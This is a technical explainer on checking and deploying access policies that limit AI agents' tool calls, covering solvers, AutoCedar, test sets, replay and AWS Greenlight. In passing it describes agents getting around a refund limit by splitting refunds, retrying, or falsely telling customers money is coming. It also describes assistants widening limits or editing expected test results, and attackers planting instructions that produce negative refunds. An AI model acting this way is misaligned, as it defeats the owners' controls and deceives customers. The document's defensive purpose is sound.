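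O: r = "support-eu" ∧ o begins with "EU-" ∧ 0 < a ≤ 500

N: O ∨ (r = "supervisor" ∧ a ≤ 2000)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The comparison needs two formulas:

| Question | Formula | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new policy allow anything the old one denies? | N ∧ ¬O | yes, for example r = "supervisor", a = 700 |
| Does the old policy allow anything the new one denies? | O ∧ ¬N | no such request exists |

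The solver can answer the second question without trying any amounts. N includes everything in O, so no request can satisfy O and fail N. The result is "more permissive".

The retailer also expected that result, so the error is easy to miss. The change was meant to allow more, including a supervisor refunding 700 euros. The solver may return any request that fits the formula, so the first counterexample may be this intended refund rather than the troubling request.

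A comparison with a ceiling is more useful here. The retailer can write a second Cedar policy that permits all refunds from 1 to 2,000 euros and use it only for checking:

C: 0 < a ≤ 2000

The formula N ∧ ¬C has a solution only if the new policy allows a refund outside that range. One solution is r = "supervisor" and a = −40. Once the retailer adds `context.input.amount > 0` to the supervisor rule, the formula has no solution, which proves that the policy allows no refund outside the range.

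When a change isn't meant to affect who has access, the old policy is a good reference for checking the new one. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people see their own photos and everyone's public ones. To make this policy easier to read, a developer splits it into two permits and a `forbid` for private photos. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the `forbid` also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the permit for public photos makes the two versions equivalent.

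Cedar Analysis can also examine a single set of policies without a reference. It looks for permits that another permit already covers, and for kinds of request that the whole set denies. The second check would find a tool that has no permit, like the retail bank's `verify_identity`.

Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found redundant or overlapping rules in three of them. A typical query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and no application took longer than seven seconds in total, so an organisation could run the analysis on every change.

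Torlak's proofs show that the analysis misses no violation and raises no false alarm if the solver is correct and the request's data is complete. The proofs cover a version written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The production version is in Rust, and AWS tests it against the Lean version every day with random inputs.

These guarantees don't extend to Dogwood's conditions on past events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood turns each such condition into a field that it fills in before Cedar evaluates the policy. An owner could do the same by hand for the transfer rule, replacing "identity check in the last 15 minutes" with a yes-or-no field, and then analyse the resulting Cedar policy. A proof would hold for either value of the field, but it wouldn't show that the original condition checks for the right event. The solver might also return impossible cases, such as an identity check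 in the last 15 minutes but none in the last 30, because the formula doesn't connect the fields for those two conditions.

### The same checks for IAM policies

An owner who generates an IAM policy from logs or code can use similar checks in IAM Access Analyzer. Its basic validation is free. It compares a policy with IAM's grammar and AWS's recommended practices, and returns errors, security warnings, general warnings and suggestions. It can catch an action that doesn't exist, such as the `s3:HeadBucket` that a coding assistant invented.

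Three further checks test what a policy allows:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one doesn't |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | whether a policy allows any of the actions or resources on a list |
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | whether a resource's policy gives the public access to it |

`CheckAccessNotGranted` suits an owner who can list the actions a policy must never allow. For the maintenance agent, the list would include `ec2:TerminateInstances` and `ec2:DeleteSnapshot`. `CheckNoNewAccess` can enforce a broader limit if the owner supplies a reference policy as the "existing" one.

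The same check can enforce a minimum set of permissions if the owner submits the generated policy as the existing policy and a policy listing the agent's essential operations as the update. The check then passes only if the generated policy already allows every essential operation. The maintenance agent's log-based draft would fail because it lacks `ec2:CopySnapshot`, and the owner would find out in October instead of on 31 December.

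These checks examine only the policy text the owner submits, so they can miss access the role gets from other policies. The maintenance role's main policy would pass a check that it doesn't allow `ec2:TerminateInstances`, even though the role's second policy allows that action. The owner has to check every policy that grants the role access, including those attached to resources.

Access Analyzer relies on Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates IAM policies into formulas. Torlak says Zelkova runs a billion times a day and describes its translation as sound but not complete. A pass is therefore reliable, but a failure may be a false alarm, so an owner should check whether a real request could cause the failure before changing the policy.

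### How AutoCedar builds a target from sentences

The comparisons so far need a ceiling, floor or older policy, and a new agent may have none of these. AutoCedar (Vatsa and colleagues, July 2026) builds the ceilings and floors from the written rules before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves these ceilings and floors in small pieces.

Their example is a musician's web app for sharing an album, with a document of six sentences. The first is background. AutoCedar uses the other five like this:

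| Sentence | Role in the target | Condition in Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Requests not described here are denied | makes the list of permissions complete | none |
| Band members may download any track | one way to download | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download any track | another way to download | `principal.isProducer` |
| No one may download a track that is under embargo | limits every download | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
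| Fans may stream a track once it is released | one way to stream | `principal.isFan == true && resource.isReleased == true` |

AutoCedar starts with the schema. If the application doesn't have one, the model proposes it one declaration at a time, and the reviewer approves or rejects each. The schema determines what later conditions can express. The model linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. If it had instead given each user a role such as "band member", a member of any band could have downloaded the album. No later check could have detected the mistake, because every check uses the same schema.

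Next, the model records how the sentences relate to each other. The word "also" shows that being the producer is a second way to qualify. Without it, a reader might think that only someone who is both a band member and the producer may download. The embargo applies in either case. If a document doesn't make clear whether its list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer.

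The model then writes each requirement as a separate condition. Cedar's tools check that each condition is valid, allows at least one request but not all, and causes no errors. The reviewer then compares a plain-English version of the condition with the source sentence.

An ordinary program calculates the target from the approved conditions. Write M for a member of the album's band, P for a producer and E for a track under embargo. The target for downloads is:

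- Floor for band members: M ∧ ¬E
- Floor for the producer: P ∧ ¬E
- Ceiling: (M ∧ ¬E) ∨ (P ∧ ¬E)

The ceiling is the union of the two floors, so the policy must allow exactly these downloads. This leaves no gap between ceiling and floor where a wrong policy could pass. If the list of permissions were incomplete, the embargo would be the only ceiling, and a policy that let fans download released tracks would also pass. The album's target has seven checks, including those for streaming and runtime errors.

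Only now does the model write the policy. The solver tests each draft against the target, and AutoCedar turns every failure into instructions for the next attempt. These include the direction of the error:

| Failed check | Instruction |
|---|---|
| The policy allows something outside a ceiling | tighten |
| The policy denies something in a floor | loosen |
| The policy denies every request from a set in which at least one must pass | expand |

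The model's first album policy passed all seven checks. To demonstrate a failure, Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule by hand. The solver found a case in which a producer outside the band could download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar then instructed the model to tighten the policy. The model can't change the target to make its policy pass. If the model hasn't succeeded after 20 attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

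The floors could serve as the finished policy, since joining them always satisfies a target that AutoCedar has calculated. But the model's version is easier to maintain because the embargo appears only once, as a `forbid`.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the repair loop on 100 CedarBench tasks, which come with targets already set. The model passed 94 with ordinary error messages from Cedar's tools and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions. The full loop also passed all 221 tasks in the benchmark, at an average cost of less than five cents each. This shows that a model can reach a target it is given, which is easier than working out the right target from a document.

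### AutoCedar's results

Two other experiments tested whether the policies matched the written rules. AutoCedar and direct generation both used GPT-6-Luna:

| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference | 132 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Requests that the generated schema could express | 253 of 316 | 270 of 316 |
| Expressible requests decided correctly | 109 of 253 | 268 of 270 |

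For the 200 policies, both methods received the correct schema, and the solver checked whether each result allowed exactly the same requests as a hidden reference policy. AutoCedar raised the share of correct policies from 66% to 89%. A language model produced the rules by rewriting structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are more explicit than real requirements documents. The improvement on a compliance manual could be larger or smaller.

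AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and each was proved to meet its own target. Nineteen were still wrong because their targets were wrong. In 16 of those, the target included a floor that required the policy to allow requests the reference denied, so the policy could pass the proof only by granting excess access.

The 316 requests came from documents about course registration, conference management and health records, and both methods had to write their own schemas. Most of direct generation's errors came from the health records document, where its schema used generic resources and broad actions. Direct generation got 51 of 189 expressible requests right on that document, compared with 58 of 64 on the other two. AutoCedar got 179 of 181 right on health records and all 89 on the other two, so the gap between the methods depends heavily on the health records document. AutoCedar's schemas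 also couldn't express 46 of the 316 requests, some of which describe workflows more than access rules.

### What AutoCedar can miss

The album example contains a likely error that none of the seven checks caught. The model linked the band to its own album but did not link the producer to a particular album. The condition for the producer is `principal.isProducer`, which is true of any producer who uses the app. If the app hosts several albums, each producer can download tracks from all of them.

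Vatsa and colleagues use this sentence to show how a correction works. If the reviewer decides that it means only the album's own producer, AutoCedar withdraws approval for that condition. The model adds a producer to the album's schema and writes a new condition, and the other approvals stand. AutoCedar then recalculates the target and checks the policy against all of it. This correction depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. In the album run, the reviewer was a language model, and it approved the original condition.

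Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. A reviewer might have noticed the missing link between producer and album, or might have approved the condition because it is short and looks just like the sentence it was generated from.

AutoCedar also checks only the actions that the document mentions. Suppose the app's schema included a `deleteTrack` action. Cedar would deny it by default, but if the model added a permit that let fans delete tracks, no check would fail. The sentence "Requests not described here are denied" doesn't help, because AutoCedar applies it only to downloading and streaming.

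An agent gateway makes this gap more serious because its schema includes every connected tool, whether or not the written rules mention it. The owner can close it with a separate proof. One of the five analyses that Torlak verified tests whether a policy denies every request. Running it for each tool that the written rules leave out would show whether the policy permits any of them.

### Reading a rule beside its sentence

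A person can notice what the target leaves out if the rule and its source are easy to compare. AgentCore returns each generated policy with its source text in a field called `rawTextFragment`. AWS recommends using these fragments to check that every part of the text has a correct translation.

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains an example of the kind of error to look for. The post's healthcare agent may look up appointment slots "only between 9 am and 9 pm UTC". The post also expresses this as a `forbid` with the condition `context.time.hour < 9 || context.time.hour > 21`, and describes the two versions as having the same outcome. But at 21:30 the hour is 21, which isn't greater than 21, so the `forbid` doesn't apply. If another rule permits lookups at any time, the agent can keep making them until 21:59.

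AWS tested this rule at 14:00 and 03:00 and got the expected results both times. A reviewer who checked 21:30 would have found the extra hour. It helps to work out the decision just below, at and just above any limit, as well as for negative amounts and missing values. Reviewers should also spend more time looking for excess access than for missing access, because the models Zhou and colleagues tested failed ceiling checks more often than other checks.

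Reading rules one at a time won't catch errors in how they combine. In the finance managers' policy, the network permit looks like a fair translation of the exception when read alone, but the business-hours restriction has been lost. A reviewer should therefore see all the rules for one tool together, next to every sentence in the written rules that mentions that tool.

### Translating the policy back into prose

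A reviewer who can't read Cedar needs the policy in English. The translation should come from the code alone, because a model that also sees the original sentence may repeat it and hide a missing condition. For simple rules, a fixed template like the one in Habib and colleagues' system is safer than a model, since it can't add a condition that the code lacks. A model's summary will read better but may be wrong, since even reasoning models were poor at predicting a policy's decisions in the experiment by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers.

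An English translation can also hide the error the reviewer is looking for, because it may lose the brackets in "A or (B and C)". Including specific cases avoids this. For the finance policy, the translation could include "A finance manager on the corporate network can pay an unapproved invoice at 22:00". The solver can supply such cases whenever a comparison fails, and the reviewer can judge them without knowing Cedar.

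It is unclear how often reviewers catch errors this way. Vatsa and colleagues showed 14 people pairs of Cedar excerpts, one from AutoCedar and one from direct generation, without revealing which was which. For each access request, participants chose the excerpt that handled it better. They chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers and the directly generated one in eight. The other eight answers were ties or "neither". In comments, participants criticised broad permits and schemas that lacked the fields needed to enforce a limit.

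This suggests that people can recognise the better of two policies when they have a particular request in mind. Reviewing a draft is harder because the owner usually has only one policy and no particular request in mind. The study didn't measure how many errors participants would find in that situation.

An organisation could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as Habib and colleagues did to test their automatic judge. Before a review, someone changes some correct rules, for example by removing a condition or replacing "less than" with "at most". If the reviewers find only four of ten planted errors, they are probably missing many real ones too. The organisation has to remove the planted errors before it uses the policy.

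Lack of time may be the larger problem. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Sonar in which fewer than half of developers said they always check AI-generated code before release. A reviewer with 80 generated rules may approve the last 40 without much thought. Automatic checks can at least remove the broken rules first, so reviewers can spend their time checking whether the rest mean what was intended.

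### Why a proof needs a statement of intent

Automated tools can find many programming errors without knowing what the program is for. For example, a program that writes outside its own memory may crash regardless of its purpose. Vatsa and colleagues point out that access errors are different, because whether access is wrong depends on what the program is meant to do. Letting one user read another's record is an error in a banking app but is intended in a public forum.

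A proof therefore checks a policy against something that a person or a model has already decided. If that is the existing policy, the proof won't catch any excess access it already grants. If a model writes both the new policy and the target it is checked against, the two may agree because they share a misreading. For example, if a model takes "unless" to lift the finance managers' business-hours limit and writes a ceiling on that basis, a policy that allows payments at midnight would pass. The proofs that AWS Greenlight runs on its drafts also depend on what someone has stated.

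A solver can still help owners find requirements they haven't stated. The retailer could ask it whether the supervisor rule allows any refund below one euro, and it would return amounts such as −40. Most shops would call that an error, but a shop that uses negative refunds to reverse overpayments would want to allow them.

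## Simulating the policy and putting it into service

Simulation needs only specific requests and a person who can say which should be allowed, whereas a proof needs a formal statement of what the owner wants. Simulation covers far fewer cases than a proof, but it can use real calls that nobody would have thought to write down.

An approved draft can go into service in five stages. The conditions for advancing are reasonable defaults, not an industry standard:

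| Stage | What the owner does | When the policy can advance |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | runs written requests with known answers | every decision matches |
| Replay | runs recorded calls through the policy | someone has explained every denial and reviewed a random sample of the allowed calls |
| Log-only mode | records what the policy would decide on live calls | two weeks pass without an unexplained denial, and every rule has applied at least once |
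| A few agents | enforces the policy for them | two weeks pass without a wrong denial, and the agents respond sensibly to correct ones |
| All agents | enforces the policy everywhere | it stays until something changes |

After any repair, the policy should go back to the first stage, because a fix for one request can change the decision on another.

### A test set for a 500-dollar refund limit

For every rule, the test set needs these requests:

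- one just inside and one just outside each limit
- one for each condition, in which that condition fails and all the others hold

It also needs a call to every tool that no rule mentions. The owner should work out the expected decisions from the written rule before reading the code, because someone who has just read `amount < 500` may well copy its mistake.

Suppose the written rule is "refund-agent may refund from 1 to 500 dollars at a time", and the tool takes whole dollars. The draft policy has the same two conditions as AWS's original refund rule: the amount must be below 500, and the username must be refund-agent. The gateway also has a `delete_order` tool, which does not appear in the document.

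| Test | Caller | Call | Expected | Draft's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the upper limit | refund-agent | refund 500 | allow | **deny** |
| Outside the upper limit | refund-agent | refund 501 | deny | deny |
| Inside the lower limit | refund-agent | refund 1 | allow | allow |
| Outside the lower limit | refund-agent | refund 0 | deny | **allow** |
| Wrong username | report-agent, with the role admin | refund 100 | deny | deny |
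| No username | a token without one | refund 100 | deny | deny |
| Unmentioned tool | refund-agent | `delete_order` | deny | deny |

The draft fails two of the seven tests. Replacing its condition on the amount with `context.input.amount >= 1 && context.input.amount <= 500` fixes both failures. The fifth test would catch a draft that let any administrator issue refunds, and the last would catch a permit that leaves `action` unconstrained. The gateway and the type of sign-in are also conditions, and each needs its own test if the engine serves more than one gateway or type of sign-in.

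The test value just outside the limit depends on the argument's type. If the tool declares the amount as a general number, AWS converts it to Cedar's `Decimal` type, and the tests at the upper limit use 500.00 and 500.01. If the tool takes the amount in whole cents, they use 50,000 and 50,001.

Rules with an exception need more tests. To test the business hours in the finance managers' rule, the owner takes a payment the rule allows and changes its time to 22:00. The faulty policy with two permits denies this payment if it came from outside the corporate network, so the test misses the error, but allows it if it came from the network, which reveals the error. The owner should run each test once for every way of satisfying the rule.

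Testing a rule about past events requires a short session instead of a single request. For the retail bank's transfers, one session would have a successful identity check 14 minutes before the transfer, and another would have one 16 minutes before. A third would have a failed check, and a fourth would have a check on a different account.

Cedar's command-line tool can evaluate written requests without a gateway, so hundreds of these tests can run in seconds without issuing any refunds. A few should still go through a test gateway connected to a dummy refund tool. According to AWS's *Policy Integration Examples*, an action's name includes the name of the gateway's target. If the target has a different name on the test gateway than on the live one, the owner has to edit the rules to match, and is then testing a different policy from the one that will go into service.

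The tests should also cover every route to the tool. When Microsoft tested a support agent for a bank, it found an authorisation policy that was correct but applied to only one service, which no test of the policy's text could have revealed. Microsoft also found coercive requests that structured fields alone couldn't reliably separate from legitimate ones. The gateway can't distinguish a 450-dollar refund that a customer has bullied the agent into from one the customer is owed, so a test set can't expect different decisions for the two.

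### What the IAM policy simulator covers

The IAM roles behind the tools need separate tests. AWS's IAM policy simulator takes an existing role or the text of a draft policy, along with an operation and a resource, and reports whether IAM would allow the request. It uses IAM's evaluation logic but sends nothing to the service, so simulating `ec2:TerminateInstances` doesn't terminate anything. It also distinguishes an explicit deny from a missing permission and identifies the policy statements that determined the result.

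For the maintenance agent, the owner would simulate the five operations it needs and the three it should lose. The draft based on 90 days of logs would fail on `ec2:CopySnapshot`.

AWS's documentation describes several gaps:

| Part of the decision | In the simulator |
|---|---|
| Identity policies and permissions boundaries | covered |
| Service control policies | covered only if they have no conditions |
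| Resource control policies | left out |
| Policies on resources, such as storage buckets | left out when the caller is a role |
| Facts about the request, such as tags or the network | the owner has to enter them |

The fourth row matters most for agents because their tools nearly always run under roles. An upload to an encrypted bucket could pass in simulation and then fail in service because the encryption key's policy doesn't give the role access.

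The last row can give the owner false confidence because the simulator doesn't look up the tag on the actual server. If the role may stop only servers tagged `stage=test`, the owner types in the tag `test` and gets "allowed", even if the server is tagged differently. For many EC2 operations, the owner can then use `DryRun`, which makes EC2 check permissions for a real request without carrying it out.

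The simulator also can't show which operations a tool will request or how large a refund will be. A pass shows only that the second layer won't block the work or allow any operation the owner has listed as forbidden.

### What replay can find

Replay runs the new policy on calls that agents have already made. Each record has to include everything the policy can examine: the user's claims, the tool, the arguments and the time. Rules about past events also need the earlier calls in the session and their results. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification makes the same requirement explicit. For every decision, the program running the agent passes the policy engine a snapshot containing whatever the policy needs to know about the session, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. An organisation that saved only the tool calls couldn't reproduce those decisions.

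Comparing the new decision with what happened at the time gives four outcomes:

| At the time | New policy | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| went through | allow | the call is legitimate, or both policies are too wide |
| went through | deny | needed access is missing, or the call should never have gone through |
| blocked | allow | the new policy corrects an error or adds excess access |
| blocked | deny | the call is unwanted, or both policies are too narrow |

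Replay is best at finding needed access that the policy denies. If last quarter's log contains 40 refunds of exactly 500 dollars, the draft with `amount < 500` denies all 40 in replay, so the owner can find the problem without having thought of that case in advance.

The first denial in a session is the most informative. A real agent would have responded to it by asking someone, trying another tool or giving up, so the calls recorded after it might never have happened.

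Replay is much worse at finding forbidden calls that the policy allows, because past calls include so few forbidden ones. Suppose the policy should deny one in 10,000 calls. A sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 such calls on average and would have a 74% chance of containing none. In that case, replay would find no errors even in a policy that permits everything.

### What 3,000 correct decisions prove

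A random sample can still put a limit on how often the policy wrongly allows a call. Suppose that a share p of all calls are calls the policy wrongly allows. The chance that n independent calls include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Calls reviewed, none wrongly allowed | Upper limit on the rate | Wrongly allowed calls a day at that rate, if agents make 10,000 |
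|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that somebody has judged every call in the sample against what the business wants. An ALLOW result for all 3,000 calls does not, alone, show that the policy should have allowed them.

It also assumes that the calls are independent. If the 3,000 calls come from 150 sessions of 20 calls each, one misunderstanding could affect a whole session. Counting sessions is then safer, and 150 sessions without an error give an upper limit of 2% on the share of sessions with an error.

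If errors are independent, a policy that wrongly allowed 0.1% of calls would have a 63% chance of allowing at least one bad call in every thousand. Garman used the same error rate for an agent in his keynote at re:Invent in December 2026. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports Garman's result that the agent would complete 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, also assuming independence. (ITWeb has 35%, but 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 36.8%.)

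The limit applies only if future calls resemble past ones. That assumption fails when an attacker manipulates the agent's input, because the attacker then chooses the call. Even if none of 3,000 legitimate refunds had a negative amount, an attacker who discovers that the policy allows −50 dollars can plant instructions that produce such a refund in every session they reach.

Even without an attacker, the assumption fails when the agent gets a new task. If the retailer asks its support agent to handle a product recall, the agent will start refunding old orders in bulk, and the recorded calls include no bulk refunds of old orders. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles, pero darles libertad completa* (2026) points out that agents can also behave differently after a change to their instructions, model or tools. The owner needs a new sample after any of these changes.

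### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, the gateway checks live calls and records its decisions but lets every call through. AWS says AgentCore sends information about the decisions to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. This stage uses real tokens and the current schema, which old recordings may not match. For example, if a permit checks a claim that is missing from the company's tokens, the log will fill with denials within an hour.

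Log-only mode provides no protection, so it suits a gateway that has no policy yet. If the new policy replaces an old one, switching the live gateway to log-only would stop it from enforcing the old policy. The owner should keep enforcing the old policy and test the new one on copies of the calls or on a separate gateway.

Rules that depend on past events may also behave differently once the gateway enforces them. For example, the retail bank's six policies lack a permit for the identity check that transfers require. In log-only mode the check runs anyway, so if Dogwood records its result, the log will show a denied identity check followed by an allowed transfer. Under enforcement both would fail, so an owner who dismissed the denial as harmless would stop all transfers by turning enforcement on.

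Two weeks will include most daily work but may miss month-end or year-end tasks, so the owner should run rare tasks during this stage, using test data. If a permit hasn't matched any call by the end, either its task is rare or the rule contains a mistake, and the person who asked for the rule can usually say which.

### Enforcement for a few agents, then for all

The simplest way to limit enforcement to a few agents is to give them their own gateway. Rules that name the old gateway in their `resource` line need the new gateway's identifier, or they won't match any requests there. The pilot should include an agent that does varied work, because an agent that only looks up orders would leave the refund rules untested.

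Agents first encounter denials at this stage. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* gives AWS's example of an agent that may refund up to 100 dollars and must pass anything larger to a person. The gateway can block a 150-dollar refund, but the agent still has to pass the request on. It might instead retry ten times, split the refund into two of 75 dollars or tell the customer the money is on its way. The owner should read what happened after each denial, even when the denial was correct.

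The owner should also compare the tool list the agent receives before and after enforcement, because a missing tool may be the only sign of a missing permit.

Before the pilot starts, somebody should practise rolling it back. Returning to the last enforced policy is safer than returning to log-only mode. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), Delta Air Lines built a stronger emergency stop that lets its gateway cut off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

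People can keep approving agents' actions after the policy reaches all agents, then phase out those approvals gradually. AWS's security agent Continuum starts in a supervised "learn mode", and customers let it act alone one category at a time, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents trying to thread the needle between autonomy*. Similarly, the retailer could stop requiring human approval for order lookups first and for small refunds a month later, and keep requiring it for large refunds for as long as staff have the time.

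### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight combines much of this procedure in one service. It denies an agent access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the team chooses which connections to allow. The team also selects what the language model may read when it drafts rules. The options include procedures, runbooks and tool-call logs. Help Net Security also lists security standards and graphs from AWS Context, a service that maps relationships among a company's data.

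Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. According to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*, which is based partly on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, Greenlight presents its suggestions in plain language and writes the rules in Dogwood, which developers can inspect. It translates these rules into Lean, the language in which Torlak proved Cedar's analysis correct, and AWS's own verification programs check the result. If these checks cover conditions on past events, they go further than Cedar Analysis, which can't handle such conditions.

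Before accepting a change, a team can preview which scenarios and recorded calls it would block, and so find missing access. For a change that allows more, the owner needs a list of calls that used to fail and would now pass. DonanımHaber reports that Greenlight can also rerun past sessions under new rules, which should show some of these calls. Reruns can't show a forbidden call that no past session contains.

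Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that controls an agent's contact with the outside world. Both sit outside the program that runs the agent, so the agent can't edit or skip the rules. AWS says each check adds a few tens of milliseconds. A denial comes with an explanation of the rule that caused it. LoanLogics, which audits mortgages, wants to use Greenlight to keep a record of why its agents made each decision.

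DonanımHaber gives the example of an agent with a credit card and a budget of 1,000 dollars a month. According to AWS's documentation, Dogwood limits time windows to 24 hours and evaluates each session separately. Greenlight may track the monthly total in some other way, but an owner should test such a budget over several days and sessions before relying on it.

### What Greenlight's proofs cover

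AWS has made very strong claims about Greenlight. At the launch, Garman said that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation or any way an agent can break a specified rule", according to ITWeb. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) describes the service as "mathematically proving" that agents stay within bounds. An AWS post quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) says that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

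Shawn Bice, the AWS vice-president responsible for its AI services, was more careful in an interview published on 4 December 2026 (Computertrends, *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, 2026). He said the proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool in a set and said there is no miracle solution for AI safety.

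The second half of Garman's sentence is compatible with this, because it concerns a *specified* rule. If the refund policy says `amount < 500`, a proof can show that no refund of 500 dollars or more gets past the gateway. The first half is wrong as a description of the whole service, because a language model turns the company's sentences into rules and can misread them. The same proof would hold for a policy that lets the agent refund −50 dollars. AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, but *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits that figure to unambiguous translations. The figure does not measure how often Greenlight drafts the right rule.

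Bice's second limit, that a proof covers only the modelled system, matters as much as the first. In Microsoft's banking test, a proof about the policy would have been correct, but the other services would still have been open.

A gateway also can't enforce some of the outcomes AWS promises. Bice gives the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded, and Garman described a family of four who must all end up on the same new flight. A gateway could block a booking that splits the family if a single call lists all four passengers, but it can't find them seats. An agent that makes no booking at all would leave the family stranded without breaking any rule about bookings.

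AWS wants certainty because even a small error rate can harm many customers. Bice calculated that an airline making 100,000 booking changes a day would strand 1,000 passengers at a 1% error rate. He argued in InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026) that even 99.9% accuracy isn't necessarily enough. But a policy prevents only errors that break a rule, so the agent can still choose a bad flight that the rules allow. Delta, which helped AWS develop Greenlight, still has humans supervise its agents, according to MarketBeat.

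Greenlight also leaves the hardest decisions to the customer. If the legal and finance departments make contradictory demands, the service can flag the conflict, but people have to settle it. In its announcement, AWS describes creating rules in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to give a general estimate when Computertrends asked how long it takes to convert a company's policies.

### Denials that lead to wider policies

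Once the policy is in force, every denial gives somebody a reason to change it. Suppose a customer is owed 620 dollars and the gateway blocks the refund. A developer asks a coding assistant to fix the error, and the assistant raises the limit to 1,000. The refund goes through, but the agent can now refund twice what the written rule allows. The IAM layer has the same problem because IAM Policy Autopilot can propose the missing permission when IAM denies a request.

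The test set is the best defence against this. Raising the limit to 1,000 dollars makes the test that expects a 501-dollar refund to be denied fail, so the change can't go live. This works only if the developer or assistant who edits the policy can't also edit the expected decisions. The owner of the refund rule should approve those separately. In this case, a supervisor should probably have issued the 620-dollar refund.

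AWS now offers a feature for Automated Reasoning checks that diagnoses failing tests and proposes corrections to the policy's logic, but a person still has to approve each correction. If the test itself is wrong, the correction makes the policy wrong too.

A policy can also widen in steps that each look harmless. A limit that rises from $500 to $550, then $600, then $700 passes three reviews if each reviewer sees only the latest step. Every few months, the owner should compare the current policy with the first approved version instead of the previous one.

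Temporary exceptions also cause excess access, because people forget to remove them. An expiry date in the permit avoids this, for example with the condition `context.system.now < datetime("2027-01-15")`. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether a policy can use the current time. Its bank example uses it, but its page on schemas restricts policies to `context.input`, so the owner should confirm that the permit expires.

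### Rules proposed from what agents already do

After deployment, a team can give Greenlight records of recent activity, and it proposes new rules for the team to approve. According to ITWeb, AWS presents this as a way to catch "nuances that were never written down". Some of these unwritten practices may be bad habits. Suppose the support agent has learned to split a 900-dollar refund into two of 450 dollars, and nobody has complained. A model reading the log could reasonably propose a rule that permits two refunds on the same order, and a busy reviewer might approve it because it matches current practice.

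For each proposal, the reviewer should ask which written rule or person supports it, and reject it if the only support is that agents already do what it would allow. For proposals that narrow the policy, the reviewer should instead check whether an operation missing from the recent log belongs to a yearly task, like the maintenance agent's snapshot copy.

### When a tool changes but the policy doesn't

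A policy can become wrong without anyone editing it. If a developer switches the refund tool from dollars to cents, `amount <= 500` limits refunds to five dollars, and complaints will start the same day. Other changes are harder to notice. If the tool gains a `currency` argument, the same condition allows a refund of 500 Kuwaiti dinars, roughly 1,600 dollars.

Type changes are also a risk. If the tool's schema changes `amount` from a whole number to a general number, the old comparison no longer fits. This would block refunds if the comparison is in a `permit`, and could cause an error that makes Cedar skip the prohibition if it is in a `forbid`.

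Different changes call for different checks:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule | the test set, replay and a comparison with the first approved version |
| A tool's arguments, types or units | validation and the tests at each limit |
| A new tool | a test that expects a denial until somebody writes a rule for it |
| What an existing tool does | the review of every permit that names it |
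| The agent's model, instructions or tasks | replay or log-only mode with new calls |
| The IAM role behind a tool | the simulator and the list of forbidden operations |

Each policy needs a named owner who hears about changes to its tools, because a developer who switches a refund from dollars to cents may not know that the gateway has a limit on it. Expansión cites a survey by SAP LeanIX in which 98% of organisations had deployed agents or planned to, but only 17% could see how their agents performed and whether they followed the rules, and 48% had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing them.
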